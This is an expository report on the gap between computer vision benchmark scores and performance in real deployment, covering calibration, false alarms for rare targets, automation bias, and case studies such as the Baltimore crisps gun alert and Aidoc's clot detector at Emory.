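Versions of ResNet-50 that score almost the same on ImageNet can differ more on pixelated pictures, where a version one standard deviation above the average scores almost five points higher than a version one standard deviation below it. The small differences in ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which versions would do best on damaged pictures. They predicted ObjectNet results somewhat better, especially for the larger network, where the rank correlation was 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match).

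Every ResNet-50 lost about 50 points of accuracy on ObjectNet, and the standard deviation between versions was only 0.2, so the random seed doesn't explain the large average drop. But versions with the same accuracy still made different mistakes. Two versions typically gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model for diabetic eye disease designed for clinical use. They made ten versions with different random starts and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test. There were only 287 pictures from the new camera, but the researchers' statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the whole difference. Two versions with nearly identical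 calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one, so the same confidence score would mean different things depending on which version a clinic had received.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that accuracy on new pictures often follows a line when plotted against ordinary test scores. That finding came from models whose scores differed widely, whereas the scores here differ by about a tenth of a point. A buyer can use a test score to reject a much weaker model, but not to pick the most dependable of several with nearly equal scores. Likewise, if a seller retrains a model and gets the same test score, customers can't be sure the new version will work as well on their cameras.

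### Surveillance cameras in new places

Some surveillance software learns what normal footage looks like and flags anything unusual. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tests how well this works in a new place. Rashidi built simple detectors from four general-purpose networks, which each turn a video frame into a list of numbers. A detector compares each new frame with the five most similar frames of normal training footage, and scores it higher the less it resembles them.

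Rashidi built a detector from the normal footage in each of four public datasets of walkways and campuses, then tested each detector on all four datasets. The unusual events in these datasets include people cycling on a footpath or running. The average AUC was 0.704 when a detector was tested on the dataset it was built from and 0.499, no better than chance, when it was tested on the others.

| Network | Same dataset | Other datasets | Drop |
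|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.725 | 0.490 | 0.235 |
| CLIP | 0.706 | 0.495 | 0.211 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.698 | 0.501 | 0.197 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.511 | 0.175 |

Rashidi attributes the drop to networks that represent the scene more than the event. A cyclist takes up a small part of the frame, and pavement and buildings fill most of the rest. In a new place, every frame looks unlike the training footage, whether or not it contains a cyclist. A different scoring method produced nearly the same drop on three of the datasets, so the comparison with similar frames probably did not cause it.

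He also concludes that better networks are not the solution, because DINOv2 did best on familiar footage and its score dropped the most. The table only weakly supports this, since all four networks ended up close to 0.5 and whichever started highest was almost bound to drop the most.

Rashidi carried out the audit alone, and its detectors are weaker than published ones, which often score above 0.85 on their own benchmarks. Rashidi did not train the networks for the task or let them use motion, so the size of the drop may not apply to commercial products. An installer could also build a detector from normal footage recorded on each new camera. Its score would probably be closer to the same-dataset score, at least until the season or the lighting changed.

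### What vision-language models need to see

Vision-language models can also draw on knowledge learned from text, so they may answer a question about a picture correctly without using much of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly with POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a particular object. These models convert a picture into tokens, each roughly representing one patch. When the researchers deleted a random 75% of the tokens, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%.

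Deleting tokens makes the models seem less dependent on the picture than they are, because the model has already mixed information between patches and the remaining tokens can still describe the missing parts. Lan and colleagues therefore also blacked out 75% of the picture. The accuracy of seven models with publicly available parameters fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. With no picture, it was 50–57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models needed the picture, but they could answer many of the questions from a small part of it.

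The researchers then hid or replaced the object in pictures that did contain it. The table gives the range of "yes" answers across the models.

| Change to the picture | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object blacked out along its outline | 67–94% |
| Rectangle around the object blacked out | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with something unrelated | 27–63% |

Some of these answers are reasonable, because a black shape with the outline of a cat is good evidence that the original picture showed a cat. But "yes" is wrong when something else has clearly replaced the cat. Some of those errors may be due to faulty edits, because the researchers used automatic tools to find and replace the objects.

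Offering the models a third answer, "unknown", made little difference. Six of the seven practically never chose it even when there was no picture.

A model can also recognise what is in a picture and still give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separated this failure from failures of recognition in four models with publicly available parameters. The researchers asked factual questions about pictures, such as where an insect species comes from, and removed any question that at least one of the models could answer from a blank picture. A model passed the recognition check if it accepted the correct name for the subject and rejected three wrong ones. If it passed but got the factual question wrong, the researchers asked the question again with the name included.

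| Outcome | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the recognition check | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Passed, but wrong even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Passed, and right only with the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |

Missing knowledge was usually the largest problem, and a sharper photograph would not fix it. However, the study may underestimate perception failures. Confirming a moth's name is easier than producing it, so a model could pass the check with only vague knowledge of the species. Vo and colleagues therefore describe their categories as practical diagnoses, not proven causes.

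A model may also fail to use what it has seen. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions such as "What color is the car?" about 457 pictures in which several objects fitted the question. The models gave a single answer 95.8–100% of the time. When the models first had to list the possible objects, that share fell to 10% for Gemini but was still 85% for the weakest model. A single answer isn't always a failure, since someone who asks about "the car" may mean the most prominent one. A single answer is more serious if the user doesn't realise there was a choice, for example when asking which of two similar pills is in a photograph.

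### When relying on context is a mistake

Context is often good evidence, and people use it too. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects faster in their usual surroundings. In Cummings's example, drivers rely on context to recognise a half-hidden stop sign. A model that ignored surroundings would probably do worse on blurred or partly covered objects. But according to the same experiments Geirhos and colleagues cite, missing context affects people much less than it affects models.

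Relying on context is a mistake when the object doesn't always appear in that context in deployment. An app for farmers can use grass to help recognise cows if the cows are always in fields, but not if it must also find cows in barns. Context is also misleading when it outweighs what the picture plainly shows, as when a model still reports a cat after someone has replaced the cat in the picture with a toaster.

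In medicine, the context may result from the diagnosis the model is supposed to make. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around spots they already considered cancerous. A patient whose skin no doctor has examined won't have those marks.

External validation can miss this kind of shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube instead of the lung collapse could do well at every hospital, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes. In an emergency department, it might then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Scoring the model separately on patients without a tube would reveal the problem.

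## Thresholds, rare targets and people's response to alarms

Even a model that relies on the right features will produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. The harm then depends on how people respond to the alarms, because they may act on a false one or ignore a correct one.

### Why most alarms for a rare target are false

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detector's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence of the target. If the prevalence is p, a share p × sensitivity of all inputs produces a correct alarm, and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) produces a false one. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

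precision = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose a weapon detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, and one school entry in 100,000 involves a weapon. Ten million entries would include 100 weapons, and the detector would find 95 of them. The other 9,999,900 entries would set off about 10,000 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 alarms, or 0.94%, would be correct. A school with 2,000 entries a day would get about two false alarms daily and one correct alarm every 53 school days.

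The table shows the precision of the same detector at other prevalences.

| Share of entries with a weapon | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% |

A seller who tested the detector on a set of pictures, half of which showed guns, could truthfully report that 99.9% of its alarms were correct. At the school, that precision would be 99 percentage points lower, even though the detector told guns from other objects as well as it had in the test.

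Even if the detector found every gun, precision would rise only to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be correct, false alarms would have to fall from one in 1,000 entries to about one in 105,000.

Specificity also depends on what counts as one input. If 7,000 cameras each supplied one frame a second for ten hours a day, the software would examine 252 million frames daily. A specificity of 99.9% per frame would mean about 252,000 false alarms a day. A buyer needs to know whether a seller's figure refers to frames, people or days.

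Some products raise far more alarms than the detector in this example. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use sensors instead of pictures, at 27 high schools in Baltimore City. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert, or about 4,200 a day. Nearly all the alerts were for things like laptops and drink containers, and the scanners found no weapons in a school year.

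Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs. An alarm is worth raising if

probability of a target × cost of a miss > probability of no target × cost of a false alarm

If missing a gun is 100,000 times as bad as having a trained reviewer check a picture, even a picture with a one in 10,000 chance of showing a gun is worth checking. If the alarm instead sends armed police to a group of teenagers, a false alarm does much more harm, and the same threshold may be far too low.

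University of Virginia researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson similarly compare policing with medical testing in Salon. Tests for infectious diseases often allow extra false positives to avoid missing contagious patients, and medical staff then look into each case. Lungu and Johnson argue that in policing, vendors or agencies set the threshold quietly and the public rarely debates it.

A human check can raise precision considerably. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the correct alarms in the weapon example and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about 90 correct alarms and 500 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.94% to 15%. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but an object that looks enough like a gun to trigger a false alarm may well fool the reviewer too.

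### Searching a large collection of faces

In face recognition, each extra face in the database adds another chance of a false match. If two strangers match with probability f, searching a database of N strangers returns N × f false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

The table below assumes that strangers match once in a million comparisons, that the culprit is in the database in half of all searches, and that the system finds 90% of the culprits who are there. A hundred searches then produce 45 correct matches, whatever the size of the database.

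| Faces in the database | False matches per search | Chance of at least one | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 31% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

A real database of ten million faces would probably include more of the culprits than one of 1,000, so precision would fall somewhat less steeply than this. The operator can also raise the threshold as the database grows, but the system will then miss more culprits.

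A larger database also makes human checking harder. The most similar stranger among ten million people will usually look more like the suspect than the most similar among 1,000. An investigator who agrees that the two faces look alike adds little evidence, because the software chose that face for its resemblance. If the search always returns candidates and the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong.

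### Confidence scores and unknown objects

People could judge an alarm better if the confidence score beside it showed how often such alarms are correct. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, describes the usual way to check whether scores match accuracy. Testers sort a model's predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by group size.

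Suppose a model labels 600 pictures with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and labels another 400 harder pictures with 70% confidence and gets 50% right. It is overconfident by 5 points on the first group and 20 points on the second, so its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points.

Valdenegro-Toro gives examples of the problem in a standard object detector. It labelled an okonomiyaki, a Japanese savoury pancake, as a bowl with 73% confidence and as a pizza with 78%. In a picture converted to greyscale, it labelled plates of food as people with 77% and 81% confidence. He also listed 16 practical applications of computer vision, such as fruit picking and pedestrian tracking, and found that 15 used no method for estimating uncertainty. The remaining one averaged several models to improve accuracy but didn't use the differences between their outputs to warn the user.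 He chose the applications himself and published the list in 2021, so it is only a rough guide to current practice.

A score that is well calibrated on the test pictures can be far too high in deployment if the target is rarer there. Suppose half the test pictures show guns, and 90% of the pictures scored 0.9 do. A score of 0.9 then raises the odds of a gun ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. If only one in 100,000 pictures in deployment shows a gun, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.009%. Warden recommends estimating how common each class will be in deployment and correcting the scores accordingly.

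This correction doesn't help with an object that is missing from the model's list of labels. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each label and converts it to a percentage with the softmax formula:

share for label j = exp(zⱼ) / sum of exp(z) over all labels

The shares always add up to 100%, so some label has to get the largest share. Suppose a plant disease model with the labels "healthy", "rust" and "blight" is shown a photo of a keyboard and gives it raw scores of 0, 0 and 2. The formula turns these into 11%, 11% and 79%, so the app reports blight with apparent confidence. Raw scores of 10, 10 and 12 would produce the same percentages, so the conversion discards any sign that the picture resembles nothing on the list.

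Warden explains that adding an "unknown" label, the obvious remedy, is difficult because developers have to choose examples for it from an almost limitless range of pictures. If they include a dog breed that closely resembles one on the list, the model may start labelling the listed breed "unknown". He suggests a separate model that first checks whether the picture shows a leaf at all, or an app that guides the user to photograph the right thing.

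Vision-language models can answer "I don't know", but those that Lan and colleagues tested rarely did. A model's stated confidence is not a dependable guide either. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to state their confidence and found it often poorly calibrated across several kinds of task. Models designed to reason with images were consistently better calibrated.

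### Declining doubtful cases

A system can also decline pictures when its confidence score is low and pass them to a person. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how well this works by comparing real systems with an ideal one that declines every picture it would get wrong before any it would get right.

Coverage is the share of pictures that a system answers. If the model's accuracy on all pictures is a and its coverage is c, the ideal system's accuracy on the pictures it answers is

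100% if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the ideal system would make no mistakes at 80% coverage and would be right on 88.9% of its answers at 90% coverage. If the model declined pictures at random, it would be right on only 80% of its answers. A useful real system falls between the two, and its shortfall is the ideal accuracy minus its own at the same coverage.

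Better calibration alone does little to reduce the shortfall. Lowering every score without changing the order of the pictures may make the scores match the accuracy better, but the system will still decline the same pictures at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with CIFAR-100, a benchmark of tiny pictures in 100 categories. The most common correction, temperature scaling, consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, because it changed which pictures received the lowest scores.

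Distribution shift made abstention less effective. As Rabanser and Papernot damaged CIFAR-10 pictures more severely, the systems fell further below the ideal. The systems also fell short on slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data. The slides represent a single shift, so the evidence that the problem grows with severity comes only from the damaged pictures.

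Some of that growth follows from the drop in accuracy. If a model abstains on a random half of the images, the shortfall is 5 points when the model is right 95% of the time and 40 points when it is right 60% of the time. Either way, a clinic with a new scanner has a model that makes more mistakes and whose confidence scores don't identify enough of them for a doctor to check.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

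A human check works only if people are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists who graded mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. The radiologists believed the suggested grades came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment wrong.

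| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion, so a hospital can't count on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes. Because the experiment compared good suggestions with bad ones, it doesn't show whether AI makes radiologists better or worse overall.

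People may also stop taking alarms seriously after many false ones, a reaction known as alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms from hospital devices needed no clinical response. Most of those devices don't recognise images, but users of a gun detector would be in a similar position if 99 of every 100 alarms were false.

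Rarity can also make people worse at spotting the target. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in artificial pictures resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers searched without software, so the figures may not apply to someone reviewing pictures that software has flagged.

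### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting for a lift after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, a product that searches security camera footage for guns, flagged his packet of crisps as a firearm. Police then handcuffed and searched the teenagers at gunpoint, although school safety staff had already cancelled the alert.

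Alerts were supposed to go through two human checks. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's staff review alerts that reach a set threshold before passing them to the school. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive alerts just for information. The update also gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

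| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

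The first mistake came when Omnilert's software misidentified a bag of chips as a gun. Omnilert had claimed that the software could tell guns from phones, hand tools and other objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. The lawsuit alleges that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%.

Omnilert's reviewer then approved the picture. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, a company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen held it. He added that even in hindsight, the object looked like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. If the spokesperson is right, the picture misled the software and the reviewer in the same way, so the first human check added little protection.

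The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, but the principal noticed the cancellation only after contacting the police. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which could cause a user to overlook the later message cancelling the alert.

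The students' lawyers dispute that this was just an oversight. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their claim that she overrode the cancellation. They also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

The uncertainty had also disappeared by the time officers arrived. Omnilert had sent a possible gun for review, but the police were responding to a person "with a weapon". Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, so several could have passed it on without knowing what the others had decided. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the inspector general's finding that the school district loses control of the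 notifications once the police are involved.

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that Omnilert first said the system had "operated as designed". The district's superintendent also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, and the police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students but defended sending anything that could be a gun to trained reviewers, arguing that missing a real one would be the worst outcome. That defence is reasonable if a false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time. It is weaker if the same alert also goes to people who can send armed police before they learn that it was false.

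The inspector general found no racial bias, partly on the grounds that the software detects objects and does not use race. That doesn't rule out bias, since NIST's tests of face recognition found different error rates between ethnic groups. An investigator would need to compare false alarm rates for students of different races, which can't be calculated from one incident.

According to the inspector general, the district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit presents this as a finding that more than 99% were false positives. But an alert that needs no police response is not necessarily false, since it might correctly show a security guard's gun. Even so, a 90% confidence rating is a poor guide to whether an alert needs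 the police.

### A false face match

Face recognition software wrongly linked Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, to fraud in North Dakota. According to Lungu and Johnson's article in Salon, she had never been to that state. Police arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after her four grandchildren, and she spent five months in jail before her release on 24 December 2025.

The false match was the first error, but she stayed in jail because people either treated it as sufficient evidence or relied on other evidence that was wrong. Lungu and Johnson do not describe what human checks took place, and they include no reply from the police or the software's seller. Any checks failed to prevent the arrest, and nobody corrected the mistake for months. Because a search of a large database can easily find an innocent person who resembles the culprit, police need evidence that doesn't depend on the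 face, such as proof that the suspect was in the state at the time.

Lungu and Johnson say that lower thresholds increase the risk of mistakes like this one, which is true of systems that report only matches above a threshold. But they don't give the threshold used in her case, and a search that always returns candidates can produce a false match at any threshold.

### Home security cameras

False alarms at home are usually less serious, because the owner can check the video before doing anything. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times in May 2026, describes cameras that send written summaries of what they film. A Wyze camera in Houston reported a fire at a neighbour's house after filming a car's brake lights, and a tornado after filming a reflection in the window. A Ring camera on Long Island reported a raccoon as a bear.

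Vanessa Soderstrom became less worried by her Blink camera's alerts as the false alarms continued. She was frightened when it alerted her to someone at her glass door, though it had filmed only her niece's reflection. She was less concerned when it later mistook Soderstrom herself, sweeping the yard in brown clothes, for a brown bear. She might have reacted just as calmly to an alert about a real bear.

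The companies replied that such mistakes are exceptions, but neither gave an error rate. A Wyze executive said the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with users' feedback, but the models still have billions of situations to learn. A Ring spokesman said the descriptions may occasionally be imprecise.

Incident reports, such as those about a bear in a garden, Allen's crisps and Lipps's arrest, can't show what share of alerts are wrong either, because that calculation requires the total number of alerts. If a million cameras each sent ten descriptions a day and only one in 10,000 was wrong, there would be 1,000 wrong descriptions every day, enough for a newspaper story. A much worse product with few customers might never appear in the news. Ring's spokesman said that more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active but did not disclose how many customers use the AI descriptions.

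## What deployed systems achieved against their claimed figures

Hospitals can look up every scan their software has processed and calculate how often the software was wrong. In published comparisons, many systems missed more targets in use than in testing, but some also raised far fewer false alarms. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those who worked without it.

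### A clot detector in routine use

Mansuri and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using Aidoc's clot detector at Emory University's health system in Atlanta. Its sensitivity there was about eight percentage points below the cleared figure, and its specificity was about five points above. Only 3,279 of the 30,678 scans showed a clot, so the change in specificity affected many more scans than the change in sensitivity. The table applies the cleared and observed rates to Emory's patients.

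| | At the cleared rates | At the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Clots found | 3,110 | 2,846 |
| Clots missed | 169 | 433 |
| False alarms | about 1,630 | about 240 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 66% | 92% |

The detector missed about 260 more clots than the clearance test suggested, and raised about 1,400 fewer false alarms.

A buyer who compared only precision would have found no gap between Aidoc's own test and Emory, because 92.3% of the software's alarms were correct in both. In Aidoc's test, 214 of the 499 scans showed a clot, and the software flagged 203 of these and 17 others. The precision matched by coincidence, because clots were four times as common in the test as at Emory, which offset the test's higher rate of false alarms.

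The clearance file, in Innolitics' copy, supports the idea that a stricter threshold explains this pattern. The table shows its results for three settings.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| More sensitive | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| More specific | 86.5% | 98.3% |
| *Measured at Emory* | *86.8%* | *99.1%* |

If Emory's hospitals used the third setting, the detector did slightly better on both measures than it had in its test, but if they kept the default, it fell short. Mansuri and colleagues do not state which setting the hospitals used.

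The software may also have changed during the study, which ran from April 2023 to April 2025. The FDA cleared a newer version in July 2024. Aidoc had trained it on more data and tested it on what appear to be the same 499 scans. It found one fewer clot and raised one fewer false alarm than the old version, so an upgrade alone gives little reason to expect a different result at Emory.

Chance doesn't account for the difference in sensitivity, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 91.0% to 97.4% for the clearance test and 85.6% to 87.9% for Emory, so the gap could be as small as 3 percentage points or as large as 12.

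### How the mix of clots changes the total

A saddle clot lies across the first fork of the lung's arteries, while subsegmental clots lie in some of the smallest branches that a scan can show. The detector found 99.3% of the saddle clots at Emory but only 72.9% of the subsegmental ones, so its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of clots, as with the mix of day and night pictures in the earlier example. The table applies the same detection rates to two invented hospitals.

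| Location of the largest clot | Share detected | Emory's mix | Mostly large clots | Mostly small clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle | 99.3% | 4% | 10% | 2% |
| Main artery or not stated | about 94% | 19% | 35% | 8% |
| Lobar | 91.2% | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| Segmental | 82.3% | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| Subsegmental | 72.9% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **86.8%** | **90.8%** | **82.1%** |

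(Mansuri and colleagues give no detection rate for 573 clots in the main arteries or 58 with no stated location. The 94% is what the other rows and the overall total imply.)

The two invented hospitals differ by almost nine points, slightly more than the gap between Emory and the clearance test. Aidoc's summary doesn't give the locations of the clots in its test, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gap comes from clot location. Location probably doesn't explain all of it. Without any segmental or subsegmental clots, Emory's sensitivity would have been about 93%, still below the cleared figure, though within its margin of error.

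Detection also varied with the age and location of the clots. The detector found 89.7% of acute clots but only 65.3% of older ones. It found 95.2% when there were clots in both lungs, 82.2% when they were only in the right lung and 70.5% when they were only in the left. The software flags a whole scan, so it has several chances to flag correctly when a patient has clots on both sides. Mansuri and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few clots in the left lung alone.

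These differences make the detector less useful as a safety net, because radiologists also tend to miss small clots in outlying branches. However, doctors disagree about whether the smallest clots always need treatment, so a missed subsegmental clot is usually less serious than a missed saddle clot.

Differences between patient groups were smaller. Sensitivity was 87.3% in emergency departments, 86.5% for inpatients and 83.7% for outpatients. The lowest figure was 77.1%, for outpatients aged 40 to 65, but this group had only 83 clots. Outpatients also had more of the older clots that the detector often misses.

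### Scans and labels behind the Emory figures

Of the 40,490 eligible scans, Mansuri and colleagues excluded 8,127 with inadequate images, usually because the contrast dye had arrived too early or too late, and 1,685 with undecided reports. Aidoc's test also excluded technically inadequate scans, so the comparison is fair on this point. But neither figure covers inadequate scans, which made up a fifth of the scans the detector processed.

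The correct answers came from the radiologists' reports, which OpenAI's GPT-4o classified. It agreed with doctors on 97% of a sample of 200 reports. Excluding the undecided reports in that sample, it identified every report of a clot but wrongly recorded a clot in 8% of the reports without one. Its false-positive rate across the whole study must have been much lower. At 8%, it would have wrongly recorded more than 2,000 clots, and the detector, which looks only at the images, would have been very unlikely to flag 87% of all recorded clots.

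If GPT-4o wrongly found a clot in even 0.5% of the clear reports, nearly a third of the detector's 433 apparent misses would not be real misses, and its true sensitivity would be almost 91%. These errors would make the detector look worse than it is, while the radiologists' knowledge of its alerts probably makes it look better. Separating the two effects would require a panel of radiologists to read the images without the software, which Mansuri and colleagues considered impractical for so many scans.

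### Clots that nobody was looking for

Aidoc's separate tool for incidental clots, which appear on scans ordered for another reason, had a larger sensitivity gap. The table compares Emory's results with the FDA clearance summary.

| | Clearance test | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 159 | 37,191 |
| Share of scans with a clot | 49% | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 99.8% |

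At Emory's hospitals, the tool's sensitivity was 16 points lower than in the clearance test, in which only 78 scans showed a clot. The hospitals also ran the tool on abdominal scans, while the test covered chest scans, which may explain some of the difference. A newer version did about as well in testing as the old one. Innolitics lists its sensitivity as 91.7% and its specificity as 91.4%, on 498 scans.

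The higher specificity may matter more to a hospital than the lower sensitivity. At the rates in its clearance, the tool would have found about 410 of Emory's 457 incidental clots and raised some 3,600 false alarms. Only one alert in ten would have been correct, and many radiologists would have stopped looking at them. The tool actually found 336 clots and raised roughly 70 false alarms, so about four in five alerts were correct.

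Mansuri and colleagues also followed 1,225 patients who had a dedicated clot scan within 30 days. Radiologists reported a definite or possible incidental clot on the first scan in 91 cases, and the second scan confirmed 61 of them. The tool had flagged 42 of those 61. It also flagged seven scans that radiologists had reported as clear, which the researchers counted as false alarms. Some of these could have been clots that the radiologist overlooked, the cases where such a tool would be most useful. The published results do not include the follow-up findings for those seven patients.

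### The wider record in radiology

Mansuri and colleagues report that other evaluations of Aidoc's main clot detector found sensitivities from 63.0% to 96.8%. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-cleared clot detectors in which average sensitivity fell from 91% in internal tests to 89% in external ones, and specificity from 94% to 88%. The larger loss was in specificity, the opposite of what happened at Emory, so a hospital can't assume that its gap will follow the same pattern as another's.

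The broadest count of performance drops comes from the 2022 review of 86 radiology algorithms mentioned earlier, *External validation of deep learning algorithms for radiologic diagnosis*, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng. It grouped the drops by size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any drop | 70 | 81% |
| A drop of at least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| A drop of at least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

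The groups overlap, since every drop of at least 0.10 is also a drop of at least 0.05. Soliman, who cites the review, mentions performance deficits "as high as 24%", but seems to have confused the share of algorithms with the size of a drop.

If only chance separated the two tests, about half the algorithms would do worse on the second. That 81% did worse suggests a real and common loss, although about half the algorithms lost less than 0.05 or nothing. The review covers tests on stored images, many of them tests of research software that no hospital uses, so it doesn't measure performance in live use.

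Scanner settings are one likely cause of such losses. Soliman took a public model that finds lung nodules, which are small growths, and altered 21 scans to imitate different settings. The model found 57 of 126 nodules on the original scans and 52 or 53 when Soliman added noise to imitate a lower radiation dose. When he blurred the scans to imitate slices 5 millimetres thick, it found only 33. A hospital that uses thicker slices to save storage space might therefore miss many nodules that the same software would have found on thinner ones.

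The starting sensitivity of 45% is harder to interpret. The scans come from the same public collection as the model's training set, LUNA16, although Soliman treats them as external data. Unfamiliar scans are therefore unlikely to explain the low sensitivity, and his setup of the model may have contributed to it. The comparison between settings is more informative, though 21 scans are too few to estimate the loss precisely.

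### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had problems that its accuracy figures did not reflect. Its sensitivity and specificity had both exceeded 90% in tests on stored retinal photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) draws on observations of nurses using the system in 11 clinics in Thailand.

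In its first six months, the system refused to grade 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers. But only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. In a bright room, the patient's pupils shrink and the photograph comes out dim or blurred. Some nurses were frustrated because they could read photographs that the system rejected.

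After each refusal, the study's rules required the nurse to send the patient to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. The system also needed an internet connection. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

Refusals can make a system's performance in use fall well below its test score. If the system grades 79% of photographs and finds 90% of the disease in them, and disease is equally common in those it refuses, it identifies only about 71% of all cases itself (0.79 × 90%). The others depend on patients keeping their appointments with a specialist. Beede and colleagues did not measure the system's sensitivity in the clinics, so their study is evidence about how the system fitted into clinical work, not about wrong grades.

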